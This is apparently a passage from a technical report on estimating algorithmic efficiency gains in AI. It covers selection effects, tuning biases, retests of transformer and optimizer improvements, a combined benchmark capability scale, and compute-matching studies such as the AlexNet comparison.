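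The wider sample has gaps as well. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The leaderboard listed more than 4,000 models, but Mertens and colleagues could determine the amount of training data for only 770. These 770 are versions of 211 base models, and each version has the compute of its base model, so fine-tuning may account for much of the variation in model effects. A further 87 scores came from the leaderboard of TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro, and developers had reported some of those themselves. The sample contains no unreleased models, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because the data did not record the compute those models use while answering.

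To determine the sign, an analyst would need compute to vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of a developer's algorithms. Whitfill suggests looking for an outside event that changes developers' compute but not the quality of their algorithms. Such events may be rare. A sudden chip shortage, for example, would qualify only if the affected developers did not respond by working harder on efficiency. Whitfill also suggests running experiments in which the researcher, rather than the developer, decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

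## Published improvements tested again under equal tuning

A researcher who trains models with an old and a new method side by side can give both the same compute, so a correlation between compute and quality no longer biases the comparison. But the result depends on how hard the researcher looks for good settings. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and the strength of regularisation, which keeps the model from memorising its training data. Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and often the order of the training data. Researchers usually try many combinations for their own method and report the best. If they spend less effort on the older method, part of the apparent improvement comes from the extra tuning.

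### What the best of several runs is worth

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report how a method's best score depends on the number of runs. If V is the score of a randomly chosen run, the average best score in n runs is

expected best = sum over every possible score v of v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n].

The part in brackets is the chance that the best of the n runs scores exactly v. This happens when no run scores above v and at least one scores v.

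Suppose two methods are equally good, and each run is equally likely to score 70, 72, 74, 76 or 80. A single run scores 74.4 on average. With two runs, the chance that the best score is 80 is 1 − (4/5)^2, or 36%, and the average best score is 76.3. With five runs, the average best score is 78.5. Researchers who compare the best of five runs of the new method with one run of the old would find an average improvement of 4.1 points where none exists. Each further run adds less, and going from 5 to 20 runs raises the average best score by only 1.4 points.

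Nobody knows these probabilities in practice, so Dodge and colleagues estimate them from completed runs. Tang, Lee and colleagues showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that this estimate tends to be too low, because the formula allows the same run to count twice. If the five scores above came from five actual runs, the formula would still give 76.3 for the best of two, but the average of the better score across all ten pairs of different runs is 76.8.

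Most papers do not contain enough information for such a calculation. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that only 10% reported the number of settings tried. To see how much tuning published scores might have required, they retuned several models by random search. BiDAF, a question-answering model, needed 55 trials and 18 days of processor time before its expected best score matched the published one. They also retuned four models from a paper that had introduced one of them and compared it with the other three. The simplest baseline matched its published score after 2 trials, while the new model needed 20. The original researchers probably tuned by hand and may have needed fewer trials, but the gap suggests that they put more work into their own model.

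Which method is more accurate can depend on the number of tuning trials. Dodge and colleagues found that in sentiment classification, simple logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but lower with more.

Companies can select the best of several finished models in the same way. Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by people's votes between two models' answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could privately test several variants there and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If the scores of 27 variants followed a normal distribution, the best would on average be about 2 standard deviations above the mean. If the company releases the best variant, that variant's lead is partly real and partly luck.

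Companies that collect more of the Arena's data can also train for its style of question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports relative gains of up to 112% from limited extra data on a test with the same kind of questions. A second round of votes would not reveal this advantage, because the model really is better at that test.

### Old recurrent networks with careful tuning

An early retest used two of the three benchmarks on which Ho and colleagues later based their eight-month estimate. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, with two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network and one found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. They gave all three the same parameter budgets and let an automatic tuner choose settings such as the learning rate and the strength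 of regularisation. The table shows perplexities for networks with 22 to 28 million parameters.

| Network | Penn Treebank, best earlier result | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM had the worst result on Penn Treebank before retuning and the best afterwards. The Recurrent Highway Network improved much less, probably because its developers had already tuned it extensively. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. On a third dataset, which tests character prediction, the LSTM and the Recurrent Highway Network were almost equal. Neither beat the best published result, probably because training was much shorter in the retest.

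Luck with random seeds explains little of these differences. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds, perplexity on Penn Treebank varied by about 0.4. If that is one standard deviation, reporting the best of 100 seeds instead of the best of 10 would lower perplexity by another 0.4, or less than 1%. That equals less than a month of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues' estimates.

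The choice of settings mattered much more. Earlier researchers had often tuned a model on Penn Treebank and reused the settings on WikiText-2. When Melis and colleagues did this, a single-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 76.3. Tuning the same network on WikiText-2 lowered its perplexity by 14%, to 65.9. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, that reduction is equivalent to about 1.4 years of progress, or four times as much training compute.

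Poor tuning makes progress look too fast if it is more common among early models. An LSTM tuned well in 2017 is listed as a 2017 model, so its better score counts as progress over time, even though the basic design was twenty years old. Suppose better tuning would have lowered perplexity by 14% for every 2012 model and not at all for 2023 models, with the possible reduction shrinking steadily in between. An estimated doubling time of 8.4 months would then correspond to a true one of about 9.6 months.

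Tuning does not explain all of the improvement in LSTMs, however. The best earlier result on Penn Treebank for a 2014 network of similar size was a perplexity of 78.4. By 2017, researchers had also found better regularisation methods and learned to share parameters between a network's input and output. Removing either of these from the retuned 24-million-parameter LSTM raised its perplexity by 5 to 6 points.

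### Changes to the transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, and they kept nearly all training settings the same for every variant. To measure the effect of chance, they ran the first eighth of training five times for each variant.

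Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were usually small, made the model larger or slower, or were originally developed in the same codebase. One of the small changes, an activation function called SwiGLU, reduced the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, or about 5% lower perplexity. Early in training, the difference was already about ten times the variation between repeated runs of the baseline.

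These results might be unfair to the new methods, because the fixed settings came from an existing transformer and suited it. Narang and colleagues tested this objection on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations and reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the baseline had reached 2.182 after the same number of training steps. They also argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. That is reasonable for developers who want a quick replacement, but a method that needs a different learning rate can still save compute once someone has found that rate.

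Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer proposals in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. Their count of 20 modifications includes the unmodified baseline. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on about 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

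Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, and six were worse by at least as much. With 19 comparisons, a few large differences are likely to arise by chance. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two improvements remained, of 0.9 and 0.7 points. One of the two failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

Even the larger improvement is less certain than it appears, because three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. It came from Softpick, a method that changes how a transformer decides which earlier tokens to attend to. Zhao and colleagues ran Softpick with three seeds as well, and a test that accounts for the small number of runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying this by 19 to correct for the number of comparisons gives 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05.

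Some of the discarded improvements may still be real. Seven promising modifications completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were all compared with a single baseline run, which may have done poorly by chance, but even the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size.

An improvement can also fail a retest because it was reimplemented imperfectly. HyperConnections, a method of linking a network's layers, did worse than the baseline in this test, but Zhao and colleagues had implemented only part of the original design because their code did not support the rest. To avoid such errors, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

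### Optimizers and their weak baseline

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW is the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers report alternatives that reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. Several used a training recipe copied from GPT-3. For a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

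Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. In small models, they varied one setting at a time and repeated this until no change lowered the loss significantly. For each alternative, they then calculated how much data AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss.

No alternative to AdamW reduced the data requirement by a factor of more than about 1.4. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives reduced it by a factor of only about 1.1 and no longer improved average scores on other benchmarks. AdamW averaged 67.2% at that size, and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 67.0%. Muon and similar optimizers can also need up to 10% more computation per training step, so reducing data by a factor of 1.1 might save almost no compute.

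Using the same settings for both optimizers would also have made the comparison unfair, because weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. This weakens the case for tests that keep every setting fixed, including those by Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. Their tests measure what happens when a developer swaps in a new component and changes nothing else, which probably underestimates some components.

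The paper on the Soap optimizer was one of the few Wen and colleagues checked with a separately tuned baseline. Its claimed 1.4-fold gain was also the closest to the retest result. This supports the view that weak baselines caused much of the exaggeration.

The retests undermine estimates of progress that multiply the savings papers claim. They matter less for trend estimates based on finished models, such as Ho and colleagues' estimate, because developers rarely adopt a change that does not help them. But a paper about a useless modification can still affect the trend if its authors tuned their model unusually well. They may then report an excellent score, which puts the model in the dataset as an efficient one.

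### Retraining without the innovations that lasted

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the historical efficiency gain by measuring individual improvements. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tested several learning rates for each version of the model.

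| Change from older to newer version | Factor by which it cut training compute |
|---|---|
| Activation function, from GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Encoding of word positions, from sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, from after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation, from LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | less than 1.05 |
| Optimizer, from SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

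Gundlach and colleagues also trained a transformer with older versions of four components at once: the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute than this older one, but the measured factor was only 1.33. They suggest that the parts of a modern model work well together, so an old part reduces performance more there than it did in the older design. If so, removing components one by one exaggerates what each contributed.

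The result also depends on the choice of curve. Trends fitted across models of different sizes give a factor of 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7. In both cases, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

Replacing the whole transformer with an LSTM gave the 7.9-fold difference mentioned earlier, where multiplying the separate savings predicts 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could not easily test some other innovations at this size, so they took rough values from the literature:

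- a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token
- a factor of 3 for better training data
- a factor of 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens

Together with the measured gain, these come to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated.

If the transformer's advantage keeps growing with compute as it did in the experiments, the total efficiency gain at the scale of 2023 is about 3,360-fold, which closes most of this gap. The yearly rates are easier to compare, because that total covers 2012 to 2023 and the 22,000-fold figure covers 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues get about 2.1-fold a year, a doubling time of roughly 11 months, compared with about 8 months for Ho and colleagues.

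The estimate extrapolates far, from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of about 10^22 FLOP. Changing the difference between the two scaling exponents by up to 25%, with fitted performance at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, gives a total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over the same 11 years, those totals correspond to doubling times of about 15 and 9 months. The experiments therefore give some support to a slower rate than Ho and colleagues estimated, but they do not measure it precisely.

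Gundlach and colleagues chose the components in the table from methods that became widely used, so this sample also has survivorship bias. The components' average saving is a poor guide to what a newly published idea will save. In the tests of transformer modifications, most new ideas produced no measurable improvement or made the model worse.

Leaving out ideas that nobody adopted doesn't distort the estimate of the field's total progress, because those ideas made no later model more efficient. But the experiments also omit useful methods that are obscure, secret or hard to test in a small model, which makes the total too low. Luck is less of a problem than in the original papers, because an innovation that became popular after a lucky result would need another one in the new experiments to inflate the estimate.

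The old baseline was also stronger than most LSTMs of 2012. Gundlach and colleagues based it on the 2017 recipe of Melis and colleagues, trained it with AdamW, and searched for good learning rates as thoroughly as they did for the transformer. They left out the recipe's dropout, a form of regularisation, because removing it reduced the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a small test. This makes the comparison a fairer test of the two designs, but the measured gain excludes whatever researchers learned about training LSTMs between 2012 and 2017, so it probably understates how much actual practice improved.

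Better settings may still exist for the older methods. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on how to scale up an LSTM, whereas many researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. In their optimizer test, SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, but other researchers have almost closed that gap with the right settings. A similar discovery for LSTMs could shrink the measured gain from the transformer.

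### How tuning affects the measured rate

As with the filters in the toy model, reporting the best of several runs changes the estimated doubling time only if the number of runs, or the benefit from choosing among them, changes over the years.

Suppose the true doubling time is 12 months and researchers report the best run of each model. Efficiency varies between runs of the same model because of their settings and seeds, with a standard deviation of either half a doubling or a full doubling. The table shows what an analyst would measure over five years.

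| Runs behind each reported result, first year → five years later | Doubling time if runs vary by half a doubling (months) | If they vary by one doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 → 10 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 → 10 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| 10 → 100 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 → 1 | 14.2 | 17.3 |

The last row may describe the largest models better than the usual worry, which is that tuning effort has grown and made progress look faster. Melis and colleagues could run about 1,500 trials for a small LSTM, but nobody can train a frontier language model that many times. Developers partly avoid this limit by tuning small models and predicting the best settings for large ones. Wen and colleagues tested this with AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the loss from a full search. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit of tuning from a single large run.

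An under-tuned baseline distorts a long trend less than a short one. If better settings would have doubled the efficiency of the first models in a dataset but not of the last ones, the measured gain includes one extra doubling. Over 11 years at a measured doubling time of 8.4 months, that is one doubling out of almost 16, and the true doubling time is 9.0 months. Over two years, the same error would make a true doubling time of about 13 months appear to be 8.4 months.

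One might object that this extra doubling is not an error, because better tuning is itself progress. A developer who knows the right learning rate reaches the same performance with less compute than one who doesn't. On this view, Wen and colleagues showed that much of the improvement credited to new optimizers came from a better learning rate, not that training had improved less than people thought.

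The objection is convincing for settings that others can copy. Once someone has published a better learning rate for a common design, everyone can use it without repeating the search, so a trend for the typical model should include the gain. The objection also applies to better search methods. Melis and colleagues used an automatic tuner that needed about 1,500 trials, and they estimated that a simple grid of settings would have needed thousands more to get close to the same result.

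When every new model needs its own tuning search, the extra runs use compute that a dataset of final training runs leaves out, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from using more compute. A developer who trains 100 equally large versions and publishes the best has used 100 times the recorded compute. Any gain from a lucky random seed also won't carry over to the next developer who follows the same recipe.

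## Frontier models and all models on a combined benchmark scale

When two studies of algorithmic progress disagree, they usually differ in both data and method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, makes the effect of method easier to see because it derives several rates from one collection of models. Excluding a rougher comparison of models with similar capabilities, its central estimates range from 2.7× to 20× per year. The highest comes from a regression that describes the average model, although the toy model gave no reason to expect typical models to improve faster than the best ones.

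### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark can only rank models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. The researchers therefore combined 38 benchmarks of varying difficulty and linked them through models with scores on several. Their equation is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

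Shifting or stretching the whole scale would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The equation predicts scores of 83% and 93% for them on WinoGrande. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and the same slope, it would predict 40% and 66%.

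The researchers chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not assume any trend. The resulting capability estimates explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark scores are missing, and the average model has seven. A model's estimated capability therefore depends on which tests were run and published, and will be too high if developers mainly publish the tests on which it did well.

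The researchers checked for this by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine on which at least one of eight AI developers had publicly reported a score and ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. That is only two or three months of progress at the frontier, but by the main estimate it is also the gain from doubling training compute. If this advantage had grown from zero to 0.12 between the start of 2023 and late 2025, the main estimate would fall from 6 times a year to about 4.6.

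### Which models and scores entered the sample

The researchers preferred highly cited models and left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many coding agents for SWE-bench Verified. A little over half of the models are notable by Epoch AI's criteria, so the sample has some of the same selection effects as Epoch's database. The researchers also dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Changing this minimum had little effect on the estimated capabilities, though lowering it produced more outliers.

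This minimum favours models that attract attention. According to a reply in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which announced a public version of the scale, Epoch AI tests frontier models first and covers smaller ones less well. A large model from a leading company can easily collect four results, while a small model may need to be unusually good before anyone tests it that often. As in the earlier examples with a performance bar, this selection would make compute look less useful than it is.

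When a model had scores from several evaluation settings, the researchers kept the highest, which is a form of best-run selection. If this raised the estimated capabilities of the latest models by 0.05 units more than those of the earliest, correcting for it would lower the main estimate from 6 to about 5.3 times a year.

The main analysis starts in 2023 because the dataset has only a handful of models from the four years before. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowers the estimated growth of the most capable models from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower then, or the old models that people still test may be unusually good ones. Within the main period, a fit that allows one change in the growth rate places it in April 2024, when the rate rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

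### From capability to algorithmic quality

To measure efficiency, the researchers relate each model's capability to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

The slope k is the capability gained when training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. (It is a different quantity from the k in Whitfill's argument, which measured how latent quality changes with compute.) The term b is algorithmic quality, the part of a model's capability that its compute does not explain. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb / k) times less compute, and

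doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 × k / Δb.

The researchers estimate k within model families, as the study of METR's time horizon did to avoid the bias that Whitfill described. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability. They then calculate b for the other models and fit a line to b over time. On the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 units a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

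Using families does not correct for missing models when the researchers measure how b changes over time.

| Models that set the trend | Source of k | k | Δb per year | Gain per year (range) | Doubling time in months (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability frontier | Three families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.6 (2.1 to no progress) |
| Efficiency frontier | Three families | 0.168 | 0.37* | 9 (3 to 40) | 3.8 (2.3 to 7.6) |
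| Capability frontier, distilled models included | Four families | 0.163 | 0.3 | 5 (1 to 22*) | 5.2 (2.7 to no progress) |
| Capability frontier | All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) | 8.4 (4.4 to 87) |
| Efficiency frontier | All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.27 | 3.5 (2.6 to 4.8) | 6.6 (5.3 to 8.7) |
| Average model | Regression on compute and date | 0.12* | 0.37 | 20 (7 to 40) | 2.8 (2.3 to 4.3) |

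*Calculated from the other published figures.

The ranges in the first two rows run from the lowest to the highest value in the three families' intervals, so they are not 95% confidence intervals. Epoch AI's 2026 survey gives the first range as 2 to 50, with a lower limit of 2 instead of 1. Each family's interval covers only the uncertainty in the trend of b, not the uncertainty in k, which comes from just four models.

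### How the slope changes the estimate

The slope affects the result twice. It determines how much of the growth in capability the researchers attribute to compute, and it converts the rest into a compute saving. Both steps fit into one formula:

yearly gain = e^(capability growth / k) / compute growth.

The numerator is the yearly growth in effective compute. Capability at the frontier grew by 0.55 units a year, so with a k of 0.168, effective compute grew about 26-fold. If algorithms account for a factor of 5.9, training compute must have grown about 4.5-fold a year. This growth is inferred rather than measured, and the capability trend may include models whose compute is unknown. But the 4.5-fold estimate is close to the 5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found among the largest language models up to May 2024.

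With the same growth in capability and compute, the formula roughly reproduces the other results for the capability frontier:

| Source of k | k | Growth in effective compute | Gain after dividing by 4.5 | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98 times | 22 | 20 |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 26 times | 5.9 | 6 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21 times | 4.7 | 5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16 times | 3.5 | 4 |
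| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 12 times | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Most of the spread therefore comes from k. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 slope because it implies much faster progress than earlier studies found. But as far as they know, Meta did not distil the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models, so they found no strong reason to leave the family out. Without LLaMA 3.1, k averages 0.19 and the formula gives a gain of about 4 times a year, or a doubling every six months.

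The slope of 0.22 has a known bias because it comes from a line fitted to all models with compute estimates, regardless of release date. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope includes some of the effect of better algorithms. The researchers expected this to make k too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The interval for the efficiency frontier, 2.6 to 4.8, is narrow because the sample is larger, but more data does not remove the bias.

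The main analysis excluded distilled models, but including them changed the estimates less than one might expect. Doing so added a fourth model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and lowered the estimate for the capability frontier only from 6 to 5. Distilled models are usually smaller versions of leading ones, so few of them set capability records. They should affect the efficiency frontier more, but its rate rose only from 8 to 9 with the LLaMA slope and stayed at 4 and 30 with the other two slopes.

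These comparisons show only the effect of models that the researchers could identify as distilled. The researchers suspect that some leading models were also partly distilled, possibly including OpenAI's o3, which may have learned from GPT-4.5. Developers also rarely disclose how much synthetic training data they generated with other models. The main sample may therefore still contain much of the uncounted compute that the exclusion was meant to remove.

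### The most capable models and the most efficient ones

Models can reach the capability frontier through size as well as good algorithms, so frontier models can differ a lot in algorithmic quality. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, about a month after xAI released Grok 4. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute and had an estimated capability of 2.65, compared with 2.51 for Grok 4. With a k of 0.168, GPT-5 was therefore about 11 times as efficient, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the main rate. Some of the gap may come from GPT-5's high reasoning setting, which uses extra compute to answer questions.

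Because of such differences, the trend in b along the capability frontier depends on how each record holder achieved its score. If early leaders had excellent algorithms and later ones relied more on size, the trend would understate algorithmic progress, and the reverse order would overstate it.

The efficiency frontier consists of the models with the highest b at the time of their release, so it selects directly on latent quality. It also favours models whose b is overestimated. Underestimating a model's compute by a factor of 3 raises its estimated b by about 0.18 units, equal to six months of progress along this frontier. Models tuned to benchmarks are also more likely to appear on the frontier, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models tune for benchmarks more aggressively than other companies.

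With the family slopes, the efficiency frontier's b rises about 0.07 units a year faster than the capability frontier's, which adds up to about 1.8 doublings of compute over almost three years. If the spread is 2.1 doublings, as estimated earlier from Mertens and colleagues' results, increasing the sample from 10 models to 50 would raise the expected best by about 1.5 doublings. Growth in the sample could therefore explain most of the gap between the two frontiers.

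The gap between the two frontiers' rates of improvement is uncertain. With the LLaMA 2 slope, both frontiers improve 4-fold a year. With the LLaMA slope, the capability frontier improves 5-fold a year and the efficiency frontier 8-fold, but their intervals (2 to 10 and 6 to 10) overlap. The interval for the efficiency frontier is probably too narrow, because the usual formula treats successive records as independent observations. Records can only rise, so they tend to lie close to a line even when errors helped to set them.

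### Why the average model appears to improve fastest

The regression does not use the family slopes. It estimates the effects of compute and time together:

C = k × ln(F) + g × (years since the first model) + constant.

Here g corresponds to Δb. The researchers found a g of 0.37 units a year and an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year. They did not publish the regression's k, but these two results imply that it is 0.37 / ln 20, or about 0.12.

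The regression has a steeper trend over time and a flatter compute slope, k, than the capability frontier. Raising the trend from 0.30 to 0.37 while keeping k at 0.168 increases the annual gain from 6× to 9×. Lowering k to 0.12 then increases it to 20×. Reversing the order of the changes takes the gain from 6× to 11× to 20×. In either order, the flatter slope accounts for more than half of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

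The gain of 9 is the same as for the efficiency frontier, but even that is probably too high for the average model. In a regression, k and g depend on each other. If k were fixed at 0.168, the regression would attribute more of the rise in capability to growing compute, and g would fall:

new g = 0.37 − (0.168 − 0.12) × yearly growth in ln(F).

If average compute in the sample grew 4.5-fold a year, as the main result implies for the capability frontier, g would fall to about 0.30 and the gain to about 6 times a year. If compute doubled each year, the gain would be 7.5 times a year. With the family slope, the average model therefore improves about as fast as the two frontiers, rather than more than twice as fast.

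The regression's slope could be too low because of errors in the compute figures, or because small models entered the sample only if they were unusually good. Distilled models could explain both differences. They are often recent and small, with little recorded compute for their capability, so including them would lower k and raise g. The researchers do not state which models they used in the regression or whether they removed the distilled ones, so the 6 and the 20 may describe different samples.

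The family slope could also be wrong. It is based on 12 models from one company, and the regression's slope is close to that of LLaMA 3.1, the most recent of the three families. If compute now adds less capability than the older families suggest, the faster rates would be more accurate. But the researchers consider the regression less reliable because compute and algorithms improved at the same time.

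The comparison shows that how an analyst estimates k can matter more than the difference between the best models and the average. It does not show whether the best models improve faster than all the models developers train, because most models in this sample are famous or widely tested. Even a perfect regression would describe only the average model in the sample.

### Changes to the scale since the paper

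Epoch AI continues to update the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index corrects scores for random guessing and for known errors in the questions, according to *Included benchmarks*. For example, about 40% of the original FrontierMath problems were faulty, so a model that answered every valid problem correctly would have scored about 60%. Without a correction, such a benchmark understates the capability of the best models.

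The index also takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across providers and amounts of reasoning. Models that can reason for longer offer more settings to select from, and their best scores may require much more compute per answer. An efficiency estimate based on these scores would count gains from that extra compute as savings in training compute. However, Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that the index includes independent test results that appear regardless of how well a model did, which reduces cherry-picking by developers.

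The index switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to give better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That should help analysts judge whether a model on the efficiency frontier is exceptional or has an uncertain score. In late November, the most recent estimate of yearly efficiency gains in Epoch AI's publication list, *AI software progress*, was still the one in the February 2026 survey, which repeats the paper's figures of 6 and 20.

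Selection could also affect future estimates, because companies disclose little about the compute behind the leading reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the frontier of the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If an efficiency study has to leave out many of the leading reasoning models, it will mostly measure the group that has improved more slowly.

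The slope is also unsettled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Epoch AI's work for a slope of about 6.5 index points per e-fold increase in compute. If 14 index points a year correspond to the original paper's 0.55 units a year, the family slope of 0.168 is only about 4.3 points and the all-model slope of 0.22 about 5.6. This conversion is rough because the two trends cover different periods and versions of the scale. With a slope of 6.5 points, effective compute grows 8.6-fold a year. Dividing by 4.5-fold growth in training compute leaves an algorithmic gain of only about 1.9 times a year, a doubling time of almost 13 months.

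## The least compute that matches an older model

Comparing only equally capable models lets an analyst estimate progress without knowing how much performance each doubling of compute adds. The analyst chooses a level of performance, finds the first model that reached it, and looks for later models that reached it with less training compute. The estimated rate of progress is how quickly the lowest training compute so far declines.

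The calculation is simple, but its result depends on very few models. These are the first model, which sets where the trend starts, and each later model that matched its performance with less compute than any before it.

### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to image classifiers. Their target was AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In their training run, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the images. They then counted the compute each newer model needed to reach the same score, mostly using public reimplementations.

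| Record holder | Fewer passes through the training data | Less compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 times | 0.38 times (an increase) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

The last row is the source of the 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, and of the 16-month doubling time, mentioned earlier.

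Developers built these newer models for higher accuracy, and papers usually report the final score but not the compute used to reach 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown trained most of the models themselves, so they could stop counting compute when a model reached that accuracy. They got the figures for EfficientNet from its developers.

AlexNet's long training made the gain look larger. Of its 90 passes through the data, the last 28 raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.1%. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 18 months.

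Other details made the gain look smaller, because only AlexNet had a design and settings suited to the target, which was AlexNet's own level of accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a later network, to a size that suited the target better, it needed 2.1 times less compute. Many models had also reached the target after exactly 31 passes through the training data, when the learning rate suddenly dropped. Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate fall more smoothly, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer models two- to fourfold. If further adjustments could save EfficientNet another factor of 2, the doubling time would be about 13.5 months.

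The comparison begins with AlexNet, so it leaves out the improvements that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that these produced a larger gain than the later savings, perhaps 100-fold or more. The 44-fold gain therefore measures the fall in compute needed for an existing capability, which is only part of what algorithms contributed to image recognition.

Hernandez and Brown found a similar doubling time, 17 months, for the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. Progress was faster in machine translation, where the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, a doubling time of 6 months. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 to the same level two months later with a fifth of the compute, which implies a doubling time of 25 days. But a team that repeats its own project can skip whatever did not work the first time, and Hernandez and Brown warn against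 comparing this rate with those of whole research fields.

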